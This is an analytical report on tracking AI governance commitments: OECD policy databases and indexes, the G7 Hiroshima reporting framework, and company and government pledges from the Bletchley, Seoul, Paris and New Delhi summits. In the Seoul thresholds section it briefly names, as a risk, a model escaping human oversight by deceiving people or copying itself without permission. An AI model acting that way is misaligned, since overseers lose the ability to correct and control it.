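Aaronson also found discrepancies between the database and governments' own websites. In some cases she could find no sign of an action a government had reported, such as a public consultation. Australia had two entries for AI doctoral scholarships, with different end dates, while its own website listed one programme. Poland had two entries for its national AI policy, one ending in 2030 and the other with no end date. OECD staff explained that contact points may not have complete or current information from all the agencies that work on AI. Incomplete information seems a more likely cause than deliberate exaggeration, at least in the Polish and Australian cases, because the duplicate entries would not have made either government look better.

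The audit is less convincing where Aaronson infers from initiatives' titles that few aimed at trustworthy AI. She searched the titles for words such as "trustworthy", "responsible" and "ethical" and found 41 matches, but this is a crude test. Her list includes one Maltese framework twice and a Lithuanian committee on bioethics, and it omits Canada's directive on automated decisions. The OECD counted 170 initiatives under its own heading for trustworthy AI. That broader figure is probably closer to the truth, though it depends on how governments classified their own policies.

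### Asking governments about themselves

Nobody appears to have repeated Aaronson's audit since the OECD launched the Navigator, so it is not known whether the newer entries are more reliable. The closest thing to a follow-up is a study by Cole and colleagues of STIP Compass, where respondents also describe their own governments' policies. They examined the web text that the OECD had collected from links in six countries' entries, excluding entries that had no link or led to fewer than about 100 words. The excluded entries made up 25% of Germany's total, 27% of Korea's, 30% of Canada's, 31% of Spain's, 32% of Finland's and 47% of Türkiye's.

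An outsider who relied on the collected text would have had almost nothing to check the entries against for a quarter or more of the policies. This does not show that those policies were fictitious, because some links may have led to pages that a person could read but the OECD's software could not.

Cole and colleagues then gave the usable pages to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to fill in the same survey. In 84% to 95% of cases, depending on the kind of code, the model chose at least one code that the human respondent had also chosen. This test is easy to pass because both could choose several codes, and the model assigned 2,336 codes for policy instruments where people had assigned 1,281. Their written descriptions of a policy's objectives had nothing in common in about 36% of cases. People tended to describe broad aims, while the model described procedures. Two honest respondents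 might differ in the same way, so a policy's entry depends partly on who fills in the form.

Self-reporting has advantages, however. Officials know about programmes that never reach the international press, and they can read the documents in the original language. A foreign volunteer searching for Turkish retraining schemes would probably miss some that the Turkish contact point could list from memory. Governments also have less reason to exaggerate in a policy database than in a report that grades them, though that would change if people began to treat the number of entries as a score.

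The OECD could keep these advantages and still test the entries by drawing a random sample each year, checking the links, looking for evidence that each policy still operated, and publishing the share of entries that failed. This need not be expensive, as Cole and colleagues spent about 447 euros on GPT-4o for all six countries. Current models would probably read the pages better, but a person would still have to investigate the entries with no usable page, which most need checking.

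### How EU members carried out the Coordinated Plan

The OECD questioned governments much more closely for a project on the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI, a joint commitment that the European Commission and the member states launched in 2018 and revised in 2021. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines what the member states did, mainly after the revision. The Commission funded the assessment, according to its *New OECD-EC Report*. It is a party to the plan, although the assessment covers the member states' actions and not its own.

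The OECD started with desk research and a survey between July and October 2024. All 27 members replied. It then interviewed officials from 23 of them, partly to resolve inconsistencies in their answers, and wrote a note on each country. The interviews clearly improve on a database form, because an interviewer can ask where the money came from or whether a programme has started. Even so, the OECD confirmed each note with the government it described, and the depth of the answers varied widely between countries.

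By December 2024, 24 EU members had adopted a national AI strategy and the other three were preparing one, but only 12 had a dedicated budget for their strategy. A tracker would put the EU at 89% if it counted strategies and 44% if it counted dedicated budgets. The lower figure is also somewhat misleading, because the other members fund AI through individual ministries or wider digital programmes. The OECD found that this makes AI spending hard to isolate, and that EU funding programmes lack a label that would help identify AI projects.

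Governments reported somewhat better evaluation than Aaronson had found. More than half of the members told the OECD that they had evaluated their national strategy, but relatively few had published the results. Some members track their strategies with detailed targets while others rely on general measures of digital progress, so the OECD recommends common indicators for the whole EU.

Compliance with the plan appears very good, as all 27 members reported several initiatives under each of its themes. But the OECD also concluded that domestic agendas largely drive national AI policies. Most members had considered the plan when they wrote their strategies, but their officials wanted more practical guidance on how to achieve its aims. It is quite possible that many of these initiatives would exist without the plan, in which case it would be much less effective than the compliance suggests.

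The plan's investment target shows the same difficulty with numbers. The target was for public and private investment in AI to reach at least 20 billion euros a year across the EU by 2030. The OECD's *Measuring AI investment* puts the 2023 total at about 257 billion, nearly thirteen times the target and seven years early. The estimate ranges from 220 to 294 billion depending on the assumptions, but is above the target throughout. Skills account for 41% of the total. Research and development accounts for 13%, or about 33 billion euros, so the EU would meet the target even if nothing else were counted.

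The EU met its target, but private investment makes up 73% of the total. Governments can encourage such spending, though a boom in AI would have raised it even if they had done nothing. The total is therefore weak evidence of what any member government did to meet the target. Older investment figures are even harder to interpret because, as the OECD explains, they often mix money already spent with budgets, soft commitments and plans for several years ahead.

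### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD published the technical paper for its OECD.AI Index on 19 February 2026 (OECD, 2026). The index is meant to measure countries' AI capabilities and track how far they have implemented the Recommendation on AI. It is a composite index, which gives each country a single score by weighting and adding 28 indicators. These are grouped under the five policy areas in which the Recommendation advises governments.

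A country's AI capabilities may not reflect what its government has done. A country may have excellent AI researchers because its universities were strong long before 2019, and a government may work hard to keep a promise even though the country has few researchers. For each of the OECD's five policy areas, the table gives one example of evidence about capabilities and one about government action. These examples are illustrations, not the OECD's own indicators.

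| Policy area | A sign that the government acted | A sign of national capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Investing in AI research and development | New public money for AI research | AI papers per million people |
| Fostering an inclusive ecosystem for AI | A public computing centre open to small firms | Total computing power in the country |
| Shaping the governance and policy environment | A new law, with staff to enforce it | Firms that already follow an AI standard |
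| Building skills and preparing for changes at work | A retraining scheme | Share of workers with AI skills |
| International cooperation | Funding for a joint testing project | Papers written with foreign researchers |

To build the index, statisticians first put data from different sources into a common form. Next they fill gaps by imputation, which means estimating a missing value, for example from earlier years or from similar countries. They then normalise the indicators, because nobody can sensibly add a number of papers to a percentage of workers. A common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100:

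normalised value = (country's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value) × 100

Finally, they multiply each normalised value by a weight and add the results. The weights reflect a judgment about how much each indicator should matter.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Suppose an index has four equally weighted indicators. Three measure capacity, and the fourth counts how many of ten recommended measures a government has adopted since making its promise. Country A, which is rich, has adopted none of them, while Country B, which is poorer, has adopted all ten.

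| Indicator, after normalisation | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| AI papers per million people | 90 | 20 |
| Share of workers with AI skills | 90 | 20 |
| Computing power per person | 80 | 20 |
| Recommended measures adopted | 0 | 100 |
| Score with equal weights | 65 | 40 |

Country A leads by 25 points, although its government took none of the ten measures and country B's took all of them. Country B would overtake it only if the fourth indicator had more than 40% of the total weight. Imputation could widen the lead. If country A did not report on the ten measures and the statisticians filled in a middling score of 50, its total would rise by 12.5 points, from 65 to 77.5.

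There is still a reasonable case for including capacity, because the Recommendation asks governments to build up research and skills. An index that counted only laws and strategies would reward governments for producing documents. Levy Yeyati (2025) similarly criticises existing AI readiness indexes for rewarding formal strategies and patents while overlooking countries that put AI to use first. But high capacity today may owe little to what a government did after 2019. To track implementation, an index would be better off measuring how much a country's capacity has changed since then, compared with countries that started from a similar level.

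The index is not yet well suited to tracking whether states carry out their commitments. The OECD updates it every year but warns that the indicators and data may change, so readers should be careful when comparing years. НРАТ's *ОЕСР* (2026), a summary by Ukraine's national repository of academic texts, says that the technical paper contains results for 2023 and 2024, along with tests of how sensitive they are to the method. Such tests can show whether a country's position depends on the choice of weights, but not whether its government caused the result.

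The OECD says the index is neither a ranking nor an absolute measure of implementation, and that readers should take national circumstances into account. Elsewhere on the same website, however, the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* describes the index in one line as an assessment of "countries' progress in implementing" the Recommendation. Many readers will see only this short description, and anyone with the country scores can easily rank them.

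The index is also narrower than the OECD first planned. The OECD's *AI Index* was meant to use all ten AI Principles, cover as many countries as possible and inform the 2024 review of how governments had implemented the Principles. The index came out about two years after that review. It covers only the five recommendations to governments, not the five principles about AI systems themselves, such as transparency and safety. It also scores only OECD members, which excludes Saudi Arabia and other non-members that adhere to the Principles, though the OECD hopes to add them when it has comparable data.

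The total score is the least useful part of the index for checking a particular promise. The OECD also publishes country profiles, results for each policy area and much of the underlying data. If a government had promised to spend more on AI research, for example, a series on public research spending that began before the promise would be far better evidence than the country's overall score.

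## The Hiroshima Process reporting framework

The OECD also runs a tracker based on evidence from companies. Under the G7's Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), AI developers answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, and the OECD publishes the answers. Governments asked for this system and present it as their own achievement, but the reports are almost entirely about what companies do.

### From a promise by governments to a questionnaire for companies

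The central text is the G7's voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, from 2023. It lists 11 actions for developers to take, such as testing systems for dangers, protecting them from theft and labelling the content they produce.

In the guiding principles that accompany the code, the G7 asked organisations to act "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules. The code therefore began as a stopgap, and governments still had to write those rules. The G7 members also committed to develop proposals for monitoring tools.

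The second task became firmer in March 2024, when G7 ministers met in Trento under Italy's presidency and adopted *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*. According to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a timeline by the American campaign group Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the ministers wanted to "identify, develop, and introduce" ways of monitoring how organisations apply the code. This covers only organisations that commit to the code voluntarily, so neither a developer that never signs up nor its government breaks a promise.

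The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it that summer on 20 organisations from ten countries, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). In October the ministers resolved to finish the work by the end of the year, as the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* recounts. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications announced the final version in its *News & Updates* on 26 December, and the OECD opened it to companies on 7 February 2025.

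The G7 kept its monitoring promise on time. The seven AI promises that the Toronto analysts scored do not cover this work, which would probably have earned a high mark.

### What the OECD asks

The first questionnaire, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, had 39 questions on seven topics.

| Topic | Questions | Examples of what a company had to describe |
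|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | How it classifies risks, tests systems before release and uses outside experts |
| Managing risks and information security | 8 | How it acts on test results, protects privacy and guards model weights (the files that make up a trained model) |
| Transparency about advanced systems | 5 | What it publishes about capabilities, limits and training data |
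| Governance and incidents | 8 | How it trains staff, records incidents and tells others about them |
| Labelling AI content | 2 | How users can tell that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output |
| Research on safety and social risks | 4 | What it invests in safety, fairness and tools for tracing AI content |
| Human and global interests | 4 | Its education projects and its work towards the UN's development goals |

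Companies answered almost every question in free text, and no question required a test result, so the answers varied. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 24 reports that companies had filed by late November 2025. The shortest was 9 pages and the longest, from Microsoft, was 60. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Many companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. Most did not clearly separate the measures they had in place from those they were planning or trying out.

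Some of this vagueness came from the OECD's questions. When asked about privacy, for instance, companies tended to reply that they had policies but said little about what those policies required. Brookings, which published the study, criticised the reports from Google, Microsoft and Amazon even though all three donate to it.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions now combine tick-boxes with free text, so readers can count the organisations that report a given practice. Companies also say whether they develop models, build applications or use other firms' systems, and answer the questions that fit that role.

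The new version has questions about AI agents, which carry out tasks such as running software with some independence. Using the answers, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* found that 26 of the first 31 organisations to use version 2.0 build or deploy agents, and 20 of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks. Only eight describe assessments that cover the whole system, including the tools and data an agent can reach. These gaps would have been harder to see if organisations had answered only in free text.

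A more basic gap is that version 2.0 does not require organisations to disclose which risks they face or which safeguard addresses which risk, as *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of what the world's 100 largest companies publish about AI risk, points out. A company could therefore describe its whole risk management process without naming any risk from its own products.

### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports from 44 organisations.

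| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Italy | 0 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 0 | 0 |
| Countries outside the G7 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both years. Meta and the French developer Mistral AI have never reported, although both sat on the task force that advised the OECD on the questionnaire. Elon Musk's xAI has not reported either. An organisation can take part only if its country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group now joined to the OECD), or adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so Chinese developers cannot take part.

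The total also includes organisations far from the frontier of AI development. A Korean preparatory school has reported twice. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. Such reports do no harm, but they make the total a poor measure of how many leading developers have reported.

Some organisations that pledged to report have yet to do so. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) lists 13 companies that committed at the launch, and all 13 reported that year, though Amazon did not do so until October. When version 2.0 of the framework came out, the OECD (2026) published a longer list of organisations that had pledged to use it. Of the 55 names on that list, 20 had a report online by the end of November. The other 35 included Amazon, Mistral AI,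 SoftBank and Capgemini. They have not broken their pledge, because it had no deadline, and the OECD will accept reports for its next analysis until 15 January 2027.

### Whether anyone checks the answers

The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. Under its rules for the first version, staff confirm only that an organisation comes from an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. On its current website, the OECD warns that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them. Japan's ministry has described the framework as a mechanism for "checking the status of compliance" with the code, which suggests much more scrutiny than the OECD provides.

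The rules require organisations to attest that their answers are accurate. They also allow the OECD to remove an organisation from its list of participants for giving false information, acting against its own report or failing to report for over a year. But the rules don't assign anyone to look for false answers, so the OECD would probably depend on a journalist or a former employee to find them.

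The yearly deadline is easier to check, and the OECD seems to have applied it loosely. None of the 19 organisations that first reported in early 2025 filed again within 12 months, which is understandable because the OECD was rewriting the questionnaire when their second reports were due. Sixteen of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 have since filed using version 2.0 of the questionnaire. By the end of November, the other nine, including Amazon and SoftBank, had reports that were more than a year old and still on the OECD's website.

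Outsiders can test companies' promises when they have a rule for scoring them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on promises they made to the American government, using their public disclosures. The companies averaged 64% on public reporting but only 34% on giving outsiders ways to report problems, such as prizes for finding flaws. The OECD's first questionnaire included a question about such incentives, so a researcher could compare each company's answer with what it offers. Some promises would be hard to check with public evidence, since outsiders can see little of how well a company guards its model weights.

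### Is a voluntary report worth having?

Supporters argue that the framework gives customers, researchers and officials one place to compare companies. The OECD (2026) calls it the only global framework of its kind. Companies may also benefit. Several told the OECD that writing their first report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is plausible, but companies that chose to take part and then to answer questions about it are likely to be more satisfied than others.

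Reporting should also take little extra work for a company that already has to document its systems under EU law. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* describes an exercise by CeSIA, a French safety centre, which found that 80% of the questions in version 2.0 cover matters that EU rules also address. But only 58% of those questions, or about 46% of the whole questionnaire, align strongly or partially with the EU's requirements. A company could therefore reuse some of its work, though probably less than the 80% suggests. The reports are also public, so they could show outsiders practices that a company otherwise explains only to a regulator.

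The claim that the framework reaches beyond the G7 is weaker. Organisations from outside the seven countries filed five of the 25 reports in 2025 and five of the 35 in 2026, so their share fell from 20% to 14%.

The most serious problem is that companies choose whether to report. A company with poor safeguards has little reason to describe them and loses nothing by not reporting. The reports therefore cannot show how AI developers as a whole behave, however carefully the participants answer. Better comparisons between reports could reward careful companies, but Bogen and colleagues warn that other companies may resist them for fear of exposing their own gaps. An earlier proposal to rank or score the reports met objections.

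CAIDP welcomed the first reports as a step towards public accountability, but urged the G7 to turn the principles behind them into enforceable law. That seems the right view of the framework's limits, since it can make responsible companies easier to recognise but cannot compel other companies to act responsibly.

### What governments have done with it

Companies that take part have a modest obligation to report fully, truthfully and every year. Governments have their own responsibilities, which they have carried out unevenly.

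The G7 governments have done best at building and running the reporting framework. The OECD has published two rounds of reports and revised the questionnaire after a second pilot. The G7 leaders also promised in 2023 to keep the code of conduct under review. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire has new questions about agents, but it still follows the code's original 11 actions.

Recruitment has varied widely by country. No French organisation reported in 2025, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris. The timing suggests that a government can find participants if it makes an effort, though it is hard to prove that the French government caused the increase. Italy oversaw the framework's creation but has produced no participants. British, Dutch, Spanish and Swiss organisations took part in the 2024 pilot, but no organisation from those countries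 has published a report. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Google reports from the United States.

Governments have done least with the reports themselves. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments could favour companies with meaningful reports when they buy AI systems or award funding. This would give companies a reason to take part and officials a reason to read the answers. At their meeting in Paris, the G7's digital ministers recognised that guidelines for buying AI could help government agencies adopt it, but did not connect these guidelines to the reports (G7, 2026). The G7 never committed to using the reports in procurement, so it has not broken a commitment here.

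There is also little sign that governments turned the stopgap code of 2023 into law. The EU has its AI Act, but it proposed that law two years before the code existed, and a company can comply with the Act without filing a Hiroshima report.

### Joining the Friends Group

Governments outside the G7 can take part in the process by joining the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, which Japan launched in May 2024. The group began with more than 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*, and reported 66 members in March 2026 (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026).

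*Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, describes the Friends Group as a voluntary framework of countries that support the "spirit" of the process. Members need not pass a law, spend money or persuade any company to report, so on the scale of implementation stages, joining is close to restating a promise.

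Trackers and governments can nevertheless count it as action. The G20 analysts cited Argentina's entry into the group as part of the evidence for its perfect score on AI. In their 2025 Kananaskis statement, the G7 leaders listed the group among the initiatives through which they would help developing countries with AI. So a government can join a group to show support for one commitment and later cite its membership as progress on another.

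The group's 2026 plan contains some real activity, mostly seminars, training courses and websites. Companies lead many of the projects, and some describe work they were doing anyway. Anthropic's entry, for example, lists its existing publications and its Hiroshima report. Only four of the 66 members, the governments of Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt, are listed as project leaders. The other project leaders are companies, non-profits, international organisations, research centres and the Korean school.

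Membership of the group is only loosely connected to reporting. Thailand's foreign ministry, for example, is helping to lead workshops on the OECD's AI Principles and the reporting framework, but in January 2026 Bogen and colleagues listed Thailand among 13 members whose organisations could not report under the eligibility rules. (Three of the 13 were EU states whose position was unclear.) Organisations from only 11 countries have ever filed a report, so most members have none. A tracker could reasonably record membership as a restated promise and give more credit only when a government has recruited companies or used their reports.

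### After Kananaskis and Evian

At their June 2025 summit in Kananaskis, G7 leaders focused on spreading the use of AI. They said they would use the results of the Hiroshima Process to build trust, as part of a plan to help firms adopt the technology. Shamir and Khullar (2025) complained in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the discussions. That December, G7 ministers asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

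The ministers who met in Paris on 29 May 2026, the day after version 2.0 was launched, praised the revised framework and pointed to "significantly broader private sector engagement" in it. At that point, the broader engagement consisted largely of pledges. CAIDP had counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May, the same number as at the end of 2025.

At the Evian summit two weeks later, G7 leaders addressed AI mainly through other channels. Their *Leaders statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) assigned work on the most advanced models to finance ministers and central bank governors. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026) reported that this work would cover financial stability, productivity and jobs, and that the leaders also discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Bitter's *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox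 Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (2026) reports that they also agreed on "impartial evaluations" of AI models and common standards for assessing them. These evaluations would provide the outside check that the Hiroshima reports lack if governments carried them out and published the results alongside the companies' reports.

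## Summit pledges from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The G7 brings the same governments together every year, and analysts in Toronto score how well they keep their commitments. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park have had a different host, theme and list of signatories each time, and nobody at one summit is necessarily responsible for reporting on promises made at the previous one. The promises have fared best when a particular person or organisation had to carry them out.

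### The scientific report

Bletchley Park produced the clearest success of the series. In the UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), the summit's chair announced that the countries present had agreed to support an international report on the most advanced AI, to be published before the next summit. Britain had chosen Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, to lead the work, and would provide the secretariat. Participating countries would send representatives to an advisory panel. The report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

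An interim version came out before the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the full report followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Independent experts then wrote two shorter updates, the second of which is the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). Another full report appeared in February 2026, in time for the New Delhi summit. A strict coder could mark the first report as eight months late, since governments promised a report, not an interim version. But their statement set no timetable for later editions, so those editions go beyond what governments promised.

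Most governments could meet their share of the promise by nominating one person to the advisory panel. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative, while more than 100 experts contributed and had full discretion over the content. Giving every participant full marks would repeat the problem with the G7's Hiroshima promise, where all members got the same score for one joint act.

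A tracker needs separate entries for the report and for each government's support, because the governments as a group kept their promise while the United States stepped back from it. The United States agreed at Bletchley Park to support the report, and in Seoul its minister joined others in resolving "to work together to advance future evidence-based reports on AI risk". Bengio has confirmed that the United States commented on earlier versions of the 2026 report but declined to back the final one. Partial compliance seems the right score, because the Seoul wording does not require anyone to endorse a finished report and commenting on drafts is some help.

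### The thresholds for severe risk

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) also sets a date for the ministers' plan to identify thresholds for severe risk, but it does not assign the drafting of proposals to any body or require any government to publish anything of its own. The statement describes two dangers that the thresholds might cover. One is a model that could give terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could escape human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

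British officials made the plan sound firmer than it was. In a UK government press release from the last day of the summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they announced that countries had agreed for the first time "to develop shared risk thresholds". Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, added that countries would "collaborate to set thresholds where risks become severe". The same release includes the weaker aim, an ambition to develop proposals. Computer Weekly probably based its firmer account on the stronger wording. A tracker should score the signed text but could keep the press release as evidence of what a government led the public to expect.

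The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, where the threshold proposals would most likely appear, contains no thresholds. Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, which might satisfy the Seoul wording because it only mentions proposals "for consideration", but nobody outside government could confirm that they did. Companies, meanwhile, had promised to set their own thresholds.

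### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen AI companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the day before the ministers issued their statement. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, holds the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised that before the Paris summit it would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The framework had to explain how the company assesses its models, what thresholds would make a risk intolerable, how it would keep risks below those thresholds and what it would do if a model crossed one. The companies also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

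More companies joined later. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that officials last added names on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline.

On 19 February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), an American nonprofit that monitors AI companies, announced the results of its Seoul Commitment Tracker. The project found that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitment. It also gave letter grades based on its own opinion of the policies as written and, where it had evidence, of how companies had carried them out. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

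By that count, six companies had done everything they promised, yet none earned better than a B-. Both can be true if a company can include every required element and still do some of them badly. But The Midas Project also found vague risk thresholds at all the companies, and under the Seoul text it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". If nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a company's threshold, the company has arguably not met that part of the commitment, so a stricter coder might have failed all sixteen.

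### How later checks compare

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, keeps a simpler record of which companies have published a framework. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve as of December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists them by name, and they include ten of the original sixteen signatories and two of the four that joined later, Magic and Nvidia. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The other six signatories, including Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, had published nothing that METR counted.

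Meta and xAI appear on METR's list of companies with frameworks, although both failed The Midas Project's check ten months earlier. They may have improved in that time, but the two projects also checked different things. METR records whether a document exists and cautions that listing it does not mean endorsing its contents.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, 2025) scored the contents of the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A framework that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 51%, so companies could have done much better using practices already found in the industry.

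The 18% does not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, partly because it includes criteria the companies never agreed to meet, such as having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, for which the median score was 0%. The companies did promise to define how much risk they would tolerate, but all twelve scored below 25% on this, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also scored only what companies had written down, so a company could score well while ignoring its own framework.

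The most recent check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers nine companies with evidence up to 3 June 2026. It includes the Seoul commitments as one of 37 indicators. Seven outside experts grade each company, and the institute averages their grades. Almost sixteen months after the deadline, the experts advised both Mistral AI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) to publish a full safety framework.

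| Check | Date | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | Whether a company fulfilled every component of the Seoul commitments | 6 of 16 companies |
| METR | December 2025 | Whether a company has published a safety framework | 12 of 20 companies, including 10 of the original 16 |
| Stelling and colleagues | December 2025 | What the frameworks contain, compared with practice in other dangerous industries | Median of 18% |
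| Future of Life Institute | July 2026 | Companies' safety practices as a whole | Highest grade C+ |

The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached a danger line. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments is a matter of interpretation. The text allows a company's approach to "evolve" as long as the company explains the change publicly. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model with unmanageable risks contains no exception for competition, so continuing because a rival would is hard to reconcile with it. A company could reply that the text lets it define its thresholds using "other relevant risk factors", and that a rival's equally dangerous model is one of them. That reply may avoid a formal breach, but it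 would leave very little of the original promise.

A list of published documents would not show any of these changes, and neither would a single check of each company in February 2025. Archiving every version of a framework would help, because Stelling and colleagues found that companies had sometimes weakened their commitments without recording the changes or clearly justifying them.

### Why the companies' promises were easier to track

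The companies' commitments were unusually easy for a small watchdog to check because each company had to publish one document, under its own name, by one date. A few people could read all the frameworks within days of the deadline and publish a grade for each. The ministers had made their promise about thresholds jointly, so no individual country, such as Kenya or Canada, had to produce a document. Publicity may also influence companies more quickly than it influences governments. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI developers often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

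The nearest equivalents to the Seoul Commitment Tracker for governments are broader projects that don't grade each government on what it promised at these summits. The Toronto groups score promises from the G7 and the G20, but their analysts have used the Bletchley Declaration as evidence that a government kept a G20 promise, not as a promise to score. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reviews the summits in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), but its passage on their "concrete commitments" begins with the companies' pledges from Seoul.

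Such a tracker would take little work to start. It could have a page for each signatory of the Seoul statement, recording yes or no for whether the government has nominated someone to the scientific report's panel, published its own view of which AI risks are severe enough to need a threshold, and backed each new edition of the report. A government could publish no view on thresholds without breaking its commitment, since the ministers promised only a joint effort, but the answers would show which governments had contributed anything to that effort.

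### Paris and the money

The Paris summit produced several new organisations, including a platform and incubator for public interest AI, meant to connect public and private projects and reduce digital divides. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* quotes the summit statement as saying that "founding members have launched" the platform, so governments had already met this commitment when they signed the statement.

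A tracker would still need to check what each founding member pledged, what it has paid and what the platform has spent. The summit texts do not contain this information, and a pledge of money is little more than a restated promise until the accounts show that the money arrived. The statement credits the launch to founding members, not to all signatories, so a government that signed without becoming a founder owes the platform nothing. Dividing the total raised by the number of signatories would therefore be meaningless.

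Early press reports can make a new body seem further along than it is. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported that the summit had established an observatory on AI's energy use, led by the International Energy Agency (IEA). According to Climate Action, the agency's head had only announced that the observatory would open two months later, on 10 April, to collect data on how much electricity AI needs. The promise was checkable because it named a body, a date and a task. But the IEA made the promise, so a tracker of states should not give every signatory credit for it.

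### The two missing signatures

The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris statement. The United States gave no immediate reason. The British prime minister's spokesperson told Reuters that the country would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest", but would join other initiatives from the summit. In HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*, a government spokesperson says the text was not practical enough and offered little on global governance. If so, the statement may also be hard to track.

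A tracker cannot fail the United States or the United Kingdom for ignoring the Paris statement, because neither signed it. It should leave both out of the average but list them beside it as non-signatories. Without their names, readers could mistake the Paris score for a global one, even though it excludes the United States, where Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are based. A government that declines to sign a vague statement also leaves a clearer record than one that signs and does nothing. Both countries remain answerable for what they accepted at Bletchley Park and in Seoul.

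Published totals for the Paris statement range from 58 to 64, mostly because people counted different things on different days. The early list from the Prime Minister of Canada has 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, so news reports of "58 countries" and "60 signatories" are both right. Climate Action counted 61 countries and the same two organisations, or 63 in all. HRD gives 64, which matches Kirton's count of 62 countries once the two organisations are added. A tracker should use 60 for the first official list and 64 for the later total, and note that each includes two organisations.

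### New Delhi's voluntary follow-up

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 contained even fewer commitments that a government could fail to meet. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* describes it as a set of voluntary principles under seven pillars called "Chakras". The number of participating countries was still unsettled shortly before the summit, and a revised draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) has "[number]" in place of the total. Observers expected the final text on Friday 20 February, but Fortune reported that it came out late on Saturday.

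The closest thing to a concrete follow-up is the shared collection of tools and benchmarks, which the governments only took note of. A tracker could record whether the collection is online, who has contributed and whether anyone uses it, but this would measure the project's success rather than the compliance of the countries that endorsed the declaration.

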